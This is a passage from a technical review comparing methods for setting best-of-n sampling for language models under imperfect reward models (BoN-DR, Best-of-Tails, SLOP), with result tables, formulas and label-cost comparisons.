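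The authors tested two ways of choosing n. The first takes the n with the highest estimate. The second, the "safe" rule, takes the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single draw, and keeps n = 1 if no bound is above zero. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the 1,319 held-out test questions. The first column uses the predictor without correction.

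| Reference policy and reward model | Predictor alone | BoN-DR, highest estimate | BoN-DR, safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, OASST | +4.84 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| Llama, OASST | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Qwen, OASST | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Llama, Skywork | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Qwen, Skywork | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

For Qwen with OASST, where any selection does harm, the safe rule cut the share of harmful choices from 73% to 14%, still well above the intended 5%. Allowing pools of up to 512 raised the share to 33%. The safe rule lowers accuracy somewhat whenever the reward model is good.

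In all six cases, the uncorrected predictor chose a better n on average than the rule of taking the n with the highest BoN-DR estimate, and it beat the safe rule in five. Its estimates were biased, but the bias did little harm to the choice because it was nearly the same at every n. BoN-DR protects against a worse predictor. In the paper's simulation with rare overrated answers, a badly wrong predictor chose a pool size that lowered true reward by 0.38, while BoN-DR raised it by 0.069 out of a possible 0.071.

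A developer who can still choose which answers to label could more simply run best-of-256 once on each of the 3,973 prompts and label only the winners. This would estimate the method's accuracy with a standard error below 0.8 points. BoN-DR is therefore mainly useful when the ratings already exist. An appendix extends it to logged comparisons between pairs of answers, for developers who care about win rate instead of expected reward. The estimates also apply to Best-of-Poisson, because its expected true reward is a weighted average of the values for fixed n.

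### Best-of-Tails: a setting for each prompt

In Best-of-Tails (March 2026), Hsu and colleagues adapt the selection rule to each prompt using only the proxy scores. The method draws a pool of answers and measures how crowded the scores are near the maximum. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it assumes that the chance of a score within a small distance d of 1 is about d^(1/κ). A large κ means that many answers score near the top, which they call a heavy tail, and a small κ means that high scores are rare.

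To estimate κ, the method takes the K highest scores in the pool, with K about √n. For each one it takes the logarithm of a ratio: the next-highest score's distance from 1, divided by this score's distance from 1. ("Next-highest" here means the score in place K + 1.) The average of these logarithms is the Hill estimate, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ_0)

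and returns an answer at random with weight

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α−1))

This α is unrelated to the α in SLOP. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(score/λ), which is soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score, as in the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. The constant κ_0 is the median estimate across prompts, so half of the prompts always get an α above 1.5.

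The preference for high-scoring answers weakens unevenly as α increases. With λ fixed at 0.01, soft best-of-n is about 10^13 times as likely to return an answer scoring 0.9 as one scoring 0.6. The factor falls to 35 at α = 1.1 and 2.2 at α = 1.5. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, λ is small and the pool is large, the rule selects about as strongly as best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/(α − 1), which is 11 at α = 1.1, 3 at α = 1.5 and 2 at α = 2. Best-of-Tails can thus be seen as choosing a different effective pool size for each prompt.

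The method assumes that a crowd of high scores is a sign of danger, and the scores cannot confirm this. A crowd may also mean that the question is easy and most answers are right. The method treats two prompts with identical scores the same way, even if the top answers are excellent on one and worthless on the other. The theory behind the rule doesn't settle whether it chooses well, because the theory compares upper bounds that assume a given size of error. Hsu and colleagues also warn that scores with several peaks can distort the estimate and that the estimate is noisy for pools below 50. At n = 50, it is based on seven scores and has a relative standard error of about 38%.

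They tested the method on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, on 512 problems from MATH, and on 805 AlpacaFarm prompts with AlpacaRM as the true reward. On the three benchmarks with answer keys, they combined three language models with four reward models and used pools of up to 1,024 answers. Hard and soft best-of-n often improved and then declined as the pool grew, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails usually avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than the pessimistic method. Its advantage varied:

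- With Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, it beat every other method.
- With Llama and Llama-RM on MMLU, it matched best-of-n.
- With Gemma and Gemma-RM on GSM8K, it ended up close to the pessimistic method.

The results are almost entirely in plots, so the size of the gains is hard to judge, and the MMLU test has only about 200 questions. The pessimistic baseline may also be weaker than Huang and colleagues' original, because the paper's formula leaves out their cut-off. Without the cut-off, the rule can never select harder than best-of-2 when scores are evenly spread, which could explain why the baseline levelled off so early.

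### Labels, computation and transfer

| | SLOP | BoN-DR | Best-of-Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-reward labels | Up to 200 answers to each of 200 questions | One for each of 3,973 questions, plus those for the predictor | None to estimate κ, some to validate λ and the other settings |
| Added computation | Every model scores every answer, in calibration and in use | A pool of at least 256 answers per calibration prompt, nothing extra in use | A sort and a short formula, but pools of about 50 or more |
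| Setting varies by prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Test prompts | Held out from the same benchmark | Held out from the same benchmark | Several benchmarks, with κ_0 set from the prompts' own scores |

None of the three papers tunes a method on one kind of prompt and tests it on another. SLOP's calibration and test questions come from the same test sets, and BoN-DR's come from the training and test splits of GSM8K. Best-of-Tails covers more tasks, but it takes κ_0 from the median of each set of prompts, so its results do not show whether a fixed κ_0 would transfer from one set to another.

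Wang and colleagues suggest that when goals or failures change, a developer can update the weights without changing the models. This takes little computation, but it requires new labels and a way to notice the change. A developer could check for one by labeling the selected answer and an ordinary draw for each prompt in a recent sample. If the two differ in correctness on 30% of prompts, a sample of 1,000 prompts, which needs 2,000 labels, gives an estimate of the gain from selection with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. This check would detect a collapse but could easily miss a loss as small as Qwen's with OASST.
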